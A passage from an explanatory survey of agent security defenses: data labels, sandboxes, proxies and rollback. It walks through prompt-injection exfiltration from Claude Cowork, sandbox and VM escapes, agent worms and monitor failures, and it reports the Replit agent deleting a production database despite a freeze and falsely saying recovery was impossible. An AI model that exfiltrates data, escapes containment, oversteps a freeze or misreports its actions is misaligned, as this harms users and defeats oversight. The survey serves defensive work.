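The fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding actions, but not from tampering with the values those actions use. If Ana asked the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice, the plan could be right and the account number could still be the attacker's. A policy can refuse an account number that came from an email, but someone has to write that policy correctly. CaMeL therefore still requires some of the work that makes precise permissions hard.

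According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test Progent, and its task performance stayed comparable. Later tests confirm the security but show a larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as with Progent. As with Progent, a rival's adapted version of CaMeL may perform worse than the original.

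*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models get better at planning. However, these runs used only the fixed plan, and adding policies on data would probably block some more legitimate work. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote the study.

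Girrens and Wang measured the effect of the labels separately. Their system, SPA, fixes its plan first, like CaMeL. Without labels, it let through 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo and completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks. Adding labels stopped all the attacks but cut task completion to 29.0%. The label checks rejected about half of the plans, typically because they passed information from an outside source to a tool that required trusted input. On these numbers, the small gain in security doesn't justify the lost tasks. But AgentDojo's attacks mainly plant instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores, so they barely test whether labels catch the false account number they are meant to catch.

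Attacks of this kind are also becoming less effective against unprotected agents. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection. However, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defenses.

### Fewer approvals, and labels that last

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison understates the benefit of labels. It compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that may do anything, but many products would require the unprotected agent to ask for approval before each consequential action. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini could finish without any approval. An ordinary agent finished 24.3% and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planning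 model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a source. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can confirm the email once instead of approving ten actions. These gains exist only where people would otherwise approve each action, so a company willing to let the unprotected agent run alone would not see them.

The newest successor, *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), applies labels to shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command reads and what it downloads. It holds the command's changes to files in a separate layer and applies them only if the labels permit it or the user approves. A proxy checks each network request before forwarding it, because nobody can take back information once it has been sent.

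Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee that an action is safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task in office work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. In a separate small test without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even under the harsh assumption that the attacker fully controls the model's output after an injection.

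Flowsh also stores each file's labels with the file, which addresses the memory problem. If an agent saves an untrusted invoice on Monday, the invoice is still labeled untrusted when a new session opens it on Tuesday. SPA does the same for saved results and shows later planning models only a description of each one.

Labels can also get lost when one agent passes data to another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, three agents each ran CaMeL, and an instruction hidden in a database still caused the system to email job applicants' details to an outsider. One agent had put text from the database into its instructions to another, and the receiving agent treated those instructions as a trusted request from its user. The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. After this change, no attack in their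 tests succeeded, but task completion fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### What labels do not control

A fixed plan works best when the planner can foresee the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop, where the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. An attacker who controls what appears on the screen cannot add a branch but may be able to influence which one the agent takes.

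Labels also tend to become stricter as work goes on, because each new source can only lower trust and shrink the set of permitted readers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every value ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one value from another. One remedy is to estimate how much each source influenced an output, but an estimate lacks the certainty that makes labels attractive. *Language-Based Agent Control* limits the problem by giving untrusted material to a subagent, which keeps its tools but can make only the calls that its labels still permit.

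An agent can also reveal a secret through its choices, without copying it. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. They accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data can also act as instructions, as in a language model, because choices can then leak information efficiently.

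This kind of leak has already occurred in a product. To stop Claude from writing private data into a web address, its chat service opened only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it fetches.

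The Rule of Two and labels also don't protect against a model's own bad decisions. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and consider only whether an outsider has influenced the agent. Kolluri et al. say that labels can replace human approval as a defense against attackers, but not as a check on misunderstandings or invented facts. Meta likewise says that its rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

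The Rule of Two does not prevent harm from an agent's own mistakes. Meta's internal coding agent reads only material from vetted authors, has access to production systems and can change them with little human involvement. It could misunderstand a request and delete the wrong database while complying with the rule, and all the data involved may be labelled "trusted".

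## The case for containing the environment first

If an agent's environment has no access to a database, the agent cannot delete that database, whether through its own mistake, a user's carelessness or an attack. Supporters of containment therefore want designers to decide what the environment can reach before working on how the agent behaves inside it.

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows with each new kind of access. In 2026, Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Defenses in the model don't eliminate failures, and a boundary around the agent's environment limits the damage from the failures that remain. On a prompt-injection benchmark from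 the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Sometimes the model has nothing suspicious to notice, as when a phishing exercise at Anthropic led an employee to paste in a harmful prompt.

This approach differs from precise permissions in how it protects credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs long tasks for customers. In its first version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as access tokens. An attacker only had to persuade Claude, through an injected instruction, to read its own environment, and could then have used a stolen token to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic fixed this by moving the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Narrowing each token, the more obvious remedy, would have relied on an assumption about what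 Claude could not do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The two remedies can be combined, since tokens held outside the sandbox can also be narrow.

Containment doesn't require anyone to predict each step of a task, but someone must still choose what goes inside the boundary. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three minimum controls for coding agents: blocking connections to unknown destinations, writes outside the project folder, and all writes to the agent's configuration files. The limits on writing matter because computers run some startup files automatically, and agent products often run commands from their settings files outside any sandbox. A contained process that could edit such a file could leave behind code that later runs without containment.

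### What each kind of boundary shares with the host

Every program depends on a kernel, the core of an operating system, to open files, use memory and make network connections. The program requests these services through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the calls.

Operating-system process limits rely on the host's own kernel to refuse some of a program's system calls. On Linux, Landlock can restrict a process to certain folders and network ports, and seccomp can block whole types of system call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two. The kernel enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a process may write to. If the decision depends on the details of a request, such as its destination, the kernel pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens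 the connection itself, so the sandboxed program cannot substitute another address after the check. Sandlock needs no administrator rights and adds about 5 milliseconds to each command, which suits an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute.

Process limits still let the sandboxed program send requests to the host's kernel. According to gVisor's documentation, such a program is "only one system call away from host compromise", because an attacker could exploit a bug in any call that the filter allows. A strict filter has to fit one program, so a filter loose enough for most software leaves most of the kernel exposed.

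*The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019), a history of containers and virtual machines, defines a container as process isolation on a shared kernel. The program has its own view of the file system and running processes, as if it were on a separate computer, but it still runs on the host's kernel. A kernel bug that an attacker can reach from one container therefore endangers everything on the host.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, adds a second kernel. It runs as an ordinary program on the host and reimplements much of Linux in Go, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. When a sandboxed program asks for its process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table without contacting the host. Other requests may lead gVisor to make limited system calls of its own, but it never passes the program's call through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the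 host's kernel, which share no code. The drawback is that software cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor lacks. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and the slowdown at 20–40% for sequential file reads. Neither matters much when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware separates it from the host. A program called a hypervisor handles the few events that cross between them. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the machine must still get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines use more memory and take time to boot, but microVMs use less memory and boot faster because they leave out most of the devices an ordinary computer has. Amazon runs its Lambda cloud service on one kind of microVM, Firecracker.

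| Boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's code | What an escape requires | Start-up time in Wang and Zheng's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The host's | A flaw in a kernel function that the rules leave open | About 6 ms (Sandlock) |
| Container | The host's | A flaw in a kernel function that the container can reach | About 300 ms (Docker) |
| gVisor | gVisor, which makes limited calls to the host's | Flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel | About 200 ms |
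| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own | A flaw in the hypervisor | About 100 ms (Firecracker) |

All four share the host's processor, so none by itself prevents attacks that infer secrets from how the chip runs code. The ranking is also less settled than it appears in the table. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open whether Seatbelt, the process-limiting system on Apple's computers, is also weaker than microVMs.

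An agent can ruin anything inside these boundaries, so what goes inside them matters at least as much as the technology that enforces them.

Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who used coding agents, fewer than 40% sandboxed them. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and his university, and treats the result as anecdotal. The obstacles they described included difficult installation and awkward file sharing, which a faster sandbox would not fix.

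### Connections, credentials and folders

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source design that keeps allowed paths to a minimum. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM can communicate only through a few channels to a program on the host, which checks everything that passes through them.

One of these channels leads to an egress proxy. When the agent's code requests a website, the proxy looks up the site's network address, so the microVM never does. This closes a route that an OpenAI research agent used to get past a network filter, OpenAI reported in September 2026. The proxy refuses addresses on private networks and those where cloud machines get information about themselves, even if the site's name is on the allowlist. It connects to the exact address it checked, in case the name later points somewhere else. If the site is not on the allowlist,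 the connection can wait up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can normally see the destination but not the request. To allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, which requires configuring programs in the sandbox to trust its certificate. Sandlock offers decryption as an option. It also lets a designer split a task into stages with different limits. The stage that reads a stranger's text can run without network access, while a later stage has network access but never receives that text. Wang and Zheng propose this split because a single sandbox cannot separate the three abilities in Willison's lethal trifecta when a legitimate step needs all of them.

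Tracekit Box gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real key. When the agent sends a request to the key's service, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the key in the one part of the request where it should appear. The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read and removes the key from the service's replies. Managed Agents keeps customers' tokens in a vault, and a proxy fetches the right one for each call to an outside tool.

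An agent that cannot copy a key can still have the proxy use it, for example to delete customer records. These designs therefore also need keys with narrow permissions or checks on requests.

A sandbox can also mount a folder from the host, which lets the agent work on the user's real files. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, can mount a folder as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without deletion. The no-delete mode keeps an agent from deleting too much when it cleans up, but the agent can still ruin a file by overwriting it. Mounting can also expose more than the user intended, because a link inside the folder may lead to a file elsewhere. The software must follow links before it checks whether the agent may use a path.

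A long-running sandbox collects passwords, code from earlier projects and downloaded tools, all of which would help an attacker who took it over. NVIDIA recommends destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, for example weekly.

Every proxy and checker adds code that may have flaws. Ghosh fed malformed input to the parts of Tracekit Box that read untrusted data, and he fixed all nine problems the tests found. The system is an early version, and passing its own 13 end-to-end checks is modest evidence that it works. Anthropic found that standard hypervisors and system-call filters held up in its products, but its own code around them had flaws. It advises others to be wary of custom components.

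### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, depending partly on whether the typical user can judge what the agent is about to do.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The user's computer is never exposed, and the user doesn't have to approve commands. Before launch, Anthropic worked mainly on protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers separate from each other. The isolation that limits possible damage also limits what Claude can do, since it can't access the user's file system or keep a workspace between sessions.

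Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine because it needs the files and tools there. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Users soon paid less attention to the permission prompts, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, which cut them by 84%. Anthropic gives the blast radius as the local workspace, which is accurate for what sandboxed commands can write, but by default they can read far more.

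The design still depends on the developer understanding shell commands. A program outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a tired developer or a persuasive injected prompt can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers also reported three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before the developer had agreed to trust the project's folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code read the project's settings only after the developer agrees.

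Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic does not expect its users to judge shell commands. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Code in the virtual machine can reach only the folder the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Claude could still damage the selected folder, and any connectors the user adds give it access to other services.

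At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside program had the authority to make an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and left only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections that code can use. Anthropic also moved local connectors to the host, partly because some need to work with databases or other programs there. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Moving the connectors is probably the larger exception, since the virtual machine does not limit what they do on the host.

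The virtual machine also hides the activity inside it from security software. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork only as a single process and cannot inspect its contents. Administrators can export event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. Tracekit Box partly addresses this by keeping a signed record of its decisions about what leaves the microVM, but it does not record what programs do inside unless they try to send something out.

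| Design | Blast radius | What the user must do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (claude.ai) | One session's container | Nothing | Container start-up; no access to the user's file system |
| Local sandbox with approvals (Claude Code) | The project folder for writing; most of the computer for reading by default | Judge shell commands | Interruptions, but little delay |
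| Desktop virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The mounted folders and whatever the connectors can reach | Choose the folders and connectors | Virtual machine start-up; security software cannot see inside |

Separation can also save time. In Managed Agents, moving the agent's loop out of the container let the service create a container only when a task needed one. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

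### Delaying or reversing changes

Some changes are the purpose of the task, so the environment cannot simply block them. It can hold them until someone has checked them, or preserve a way to undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how far they can be reversed. Some change nothing, and some can be undone exactly. Others can only be compensated for, as when a user pays a fee to cancel a booking. The rest are irreversible, because no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which a system can roll back, from effects visible outside the system, such as messages and network requests. The system has to delay, audit or compensate for those.

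Like Flowsh, Sandlock can hold a command's file changes in a separate layer. When the command ends, Sandlock can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection, and a dry run shows what would change. Tracekit Box copies the project into the microVM without its credential files and returns the agent's work as a patch (a list of edits). It checks every file in the patch before changing the real project, and requires explicit consent for sensitive files. Reviewing a patch is probably easier than judging a long series of commands, although a reviewer can still miss a harmful line in a large patch.

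Snapshots let the agent make changes immediately and return to an earlier state if they go wrong. Snapshots need to cover more than the database, because an agent also downloads code and installs software as it works. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, has released two tools, StateFork and Waypoint, that save and branch a whole computer environment, so an agent can try a repair on one branch and go back if the repair fails.

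*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that plan for recovery when agents act in outside services. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, then runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. Both work only if the service offers a suitable reverse action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects were even rarer.

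### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion affected records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr, the business-software community he founded.

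The warnings were only text in a conversation, and nothing in the environment enforced them. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, which SaaStr had not realized. The agent later said that it had panicked when its queries returned no results, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, which he then restored himself. heise online adds that the app was a demo, although the deleted data was real.

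The Rule of Two and data labels would not have helped, since no attacker was involved. A permission rule against destructive database commands might have worked if someone had written one that covered the agent's command. With a separate test database, the same command would have destroyed only test data, even if nobody had foreseen that the agent would run it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The Stack quotes his announcement that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback tools and worked on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

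According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It answers questions about live data by reading a replica, a copy that Replit keeps up to date. The agent's changes to the development database's structure reach production only when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. The user judges one consequential step, with a working preview, instead of every command that led to it.

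Some risk remains. If the user renames a column and does not confirm the change at Replit's prompt, publishing deletes that column's data. The agent also writes the app's code, which uses the live database once published. A bug in that code could erase records that the agent has no permission to change.

Rolling back to a Replit checkpoint returns the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory to an earlier state, but it never affects production. By default, users can restore the production database to any second in the past seven days, and some plans extend this to up to 28 days. Users on paid plans can also schedule daily backups. However, a restore replaces all the live data. If an online shop restores its database to undo a deletion made three hours earlier, it also loses the orders placed since then unless it has saved them elsewhere.

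### Effects that cannot be undone

If the shop also emailed its customers during those three hours, restoring the database might erase the shop's record of the emails, but the customers would still have them. *Revisable by Design* classes a sent email as something the sender can compensate for with a correction. A correction may be enough for a wrong delivery date, but it cannot make recipients forget a secret. Similarly, a company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it cannot retrieve customers' medical records from everyone who has copied them. A deletion is permanent if no backup exists, and a payment may be permanent if the recipient refuses to return it.

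In these cases, the environment has to act before the effect occurs. It can save the email as a draft, connect the agent to a test version of the payment service, or keep the medical records out of the sandbox. Someone must still decide whether to send the draft, and a test payment moves no real money. Protection against deletion also doesn't prevent leaks. Replit's read-only replica keeps the agent from damaging live data, but the agent can still read that data and could reveal it through any connection left open.

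## The case that containment alone is not enough

Some security researchers think agents should run in sandboxes, but that sandboxes are not enough on their own. Almost every useful sandbox leaves some connection open, and these researchers expect data and instructions to pass through it. They also expect capable agents to find flaws in the sandbox itself.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He tries to judge between two camps. One, from information security, argues that AI companies built poor sandboxes and should build better ones. The other, from AI alignment, argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will get past any sandbox, so developers must ensure that its goals don't lead it to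 try.

Green agrees with the first camp that the companies handled containment so badly that nobody can yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure is to blame. But he doubts that better sandboxes would be enough, because agents need information from outside and tend to obey anyone who can send them text.

### Every allowed path is an ability

Green imagines a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate that visitors and packages pass through all day. The walls are still useful because they force all traffic through the gate, but security depends on inspecting that traffic.

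Claude Cowork's network allowlist has to include Anthropic's own servers, and someone outside the company reported an attack that used those servers to get files out. It began with a malicious file in the user's shared folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

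The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy checked only destinations, so it allowed an unpermitted use of a permitted destination. Anthropic had allowed Cowork to contact Anthropic's servers, which also allowed it to send files to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that intercepts traffic to its servers and passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine for that session.

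| Request from the virtual machine | Destination check only | Destination and token check |
|---|---|---|
| To Anthropic, with the machine's own token | Passes | Passes |
| To Anthropic, with an attacker's key | Passes | Blocked |
| To a site that is not on the allowlist | Blocked | Blocked |

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program. But code that gained full control of the machine could probably interfere with the proxy.

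The token check is a permission, so the repair restored permissions inside the containment. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) also considers authorization as important as containment. It gives the example of an agent that had access to a gym's booking service but no limit on whose reservations it could change.

Other allowed paths have failed in similar ways. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's sandbox for web content, which OpenAI has since fixed. Pages in the sandbox accepted scripts from a few approved sites, including YouTube, and an attacker could get one of YouTube's functions to return a script of the attacker's choosing. Microsoft (2026) found that a web page could use a browsing agent to reach a privileged service on the agent's computer. The service was part of a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. Microsoft advises that such services check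 who is calling, even when the call comes from the same machine.

Green doubts that anyone can inspect the traffic well, because agents produce more data than people can read and a person might not recognize disguised data. He expects companies to use a second, cheaper model as a monitor. A company that cannot trust its models would then have to trust one of them to monitor the others. This is too pessimistic for some paths. In Anthropic's fix, ordinary code can compare the tokens, so no model has to judge the content. But a token check would not catch a leak by email, because the leak can use the same identity as a legitimate message.

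Supporters of containment can reply that Anthropic left too large an opening. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, a vendor's analysis of the OpenAI incident, argues that the safest sandbox has no outbound network path, not even through a proxy. Instead, the operator copies the software packages that agents need into a private registry.

Such a boundary would have stopped the upload from Cowork, but it would also have stopped Cowork from working. A coding agent behind the boundary could build software from the libraries in the registry, but it could not install any others, look up an unfamiliar error message or test a fix against a live service.

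Stricter isolation also makes training and testing less realistic. Green points out that tests work best when the agent isn't certain it is being tested, and a sealed environment makes the test obvious. He quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that a model may learn behavior that fails in the real world if its training environment leaves out important parts of the task. Thousands of researchers also keep changing these environments, and any change can invalidate the assumptions behind an earlier security review.

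### What separate sandboxes share

A sandbox around each agent keeps the agents apart only if they share nothing they can write to. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's agents were "meant to be fully isolated from one another", but they found each other through a shared package store. Green emphasizes that the instructions they left there changed what other agents did.

Green considers these the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. One half is text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. The worm could spread through email, Slack, shared documents or WhatsApp instead of the package store. His example of a possible target is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which runs in a container, keeps credentials away from the model and has separate components that check its actions. He admires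 the design but still expects a worm to hit it eventually. No agent would need to leave its sandbox or have harmful goals of its own, because each would be following instructions from someone with no right to give them.

In March, Lemmer-Webber (2026) made a similar forecast in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*. At the end of September, Green still knew of no such worm outside tests, although OpenAI's alignment researchers had shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections.

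A worm keeps spreading only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If an agent passes the worm's text to *n* others and each obeys with probability *p*, *np* must be greater than 1. At the 0.1% success rate of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7, each hijacked agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. But an attacker can refine the text before releasing it to raise that rate. If 5% of agents obeyed, reaching more than 20 would be enough, which is easy in a company's Slack.

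After the phishing exercise in which an employee pasted a harmful prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt could have reached them too. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

An agent can also share files with programs outside its sandbox. *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) describes seven working escapes that Karliner's company, Pillar Security, demonstrated against widely used coding agents. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) explains that the agent stayed in the sandbox and wrote a file in the project folder, which a trusted program outside later ran. NVIDIA's advice to block writes to configuration files targets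 this kind of problem. Pillar has a commercial interest in agent security, but the weakness follows from the design, because a developer gives a coding agent a shared folder to use what it writes.

Stricter separation can solve part of this problem. A company can give each training run its own package store, or make a shared one read-only, and lose little. Separation would interfere much more with a personal agent, whose job is to exchange messages and documents with other people, many of whom may have agents too. A personal agent also needs memory, which can carry a prompt injection into later sessions. Destroying the sandbox after each task therefore helps only if the operator also discards the memory.

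### Flaws in the boundary itself

In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says of the idea, "It won't work." The rest of his post quotes *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits, which concludes more narrowly that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent that is skilled at hacking.

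Its evidence is a test of GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which it had early access. The tester told an agent running on the model to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host computer. The machine ran on QEMU, a common open-source program for this purpose. Trail of Bits counts three escapes:

- The agent built an attack on a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The attack crashed the host before the agent could read the file, so this was at most a partial escape.
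- After the tester installed the available updates, the agent combined two flaws that were already known or fixed elsewhere but were still present in the tester's older version of Linux.
- After the tester rebuilt QEMU and its networking software from the latest source code, the agent found several unknown flaws and escaped again.

The agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance, and the tester's main job was to restart the computer when it froze. People have escaped from virtual machines before, but few attackers had the resources to put this much expert work into attacking an ordinary developer's computer.

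The test measured what an agent could do when told to escape, under conditions that favored the agent. It started on the host, outside the virtual machine, which may have helped it learn what software it was attacking. When it attacked a Firecracker microVM, it crashed the host but did not escape. Trail of Bits thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but calls Firecracker a substantially harder target.

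Schneier's three-word claim is too sweeping, at least on this evidence. Some readers of his post objected that virtual machines were never meant to be sandboxes. One passed on a comment from Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain QEMU, that one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Bonzini thinks the feature should be retired. Removing such features strengthens the boundary, and most users would lose almost nothing.

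Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws first. In an earlier post, *Everything is about to "go dark"*, Green predicted that major software would probably run out of remotely exploitable flaws within two years, because developers now scan code with AI before releasing it. If the same happens to virtual machines, the objection about flawed boundaries will weaken. But a fix protects only the computers that receive it, and in the Trail of Bits test the agent succeeded partly because fixes had not reached the tester's version of Linux.

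Custom components are likely to improve more slowly because fewer people examine them. In the Cowork case, the part that failed was the proxy Anthropic had written itself. Similarly, according to The Stack, OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox with microVMs while a vulnerable service provided a way across its boundary. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that even an openly available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right tools. He says the escape surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. If he is right, better engineering would have stopped the agents OpenAI had, though it might not stop later ones.

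### What the critics would add

Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle." In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will try their hardest to find holes. Critics who share this view want developers to train models not to look for those holes. OpenAI's plan, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, combines such training with tighter network limits, confined execution, monitoring and faster incident response.

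OpenAI also intends to train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Green reads this as an admission that the models can't identify who they are working for, and he compares the task to the long and unsuccessful fight against spam and computer viruses. Training could still reduce how often agents obey strangers, and a worm spreads only when that rate is above a certain level.

Trail of Bits recommends logging and active monitoring, along with least privilege, a time limit on each run and a fresh environment for each use. A time limit is a simple defense against an agent that needs hours to find a flaw, but it rules out legitimate tasks that take as long.

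Monitoring also has weaknesses. METR's analysts used GPT-5.6 Sol to review records of the Hugging Face attack and noticed that the model often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Alderson also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Green therefore wants AI companies to have a security team with the authority to overrule researchers who ask for fewer restrictions. In August, OpenAI said it was still writing clearer rules on who could stop a run.

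## Whether permissions can bound what an agent achieves

Permission systems usually check an agent's actions one at a time, but the harm an action does often depends on who asked for it and what happened before it. Supporters of precise permissions and supporters of containment disagree about whether good rules about actions can still limit what those actions lead to. The problem is older than AI agents. In its best-known example, a computer company lost a billing file in the 1970s.

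### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

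The compiler had the right to change the billing file, though the customer did not. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. Its code had been correct until Tymshare gave it the extra right.

Tymshare first gave programs a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

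Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the debugging output there.

Agents can be confused deputies too. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can, because it does administrative work there. The agent could avoid disclosing the salaries by using the employee's permissions for the request instead of its own.

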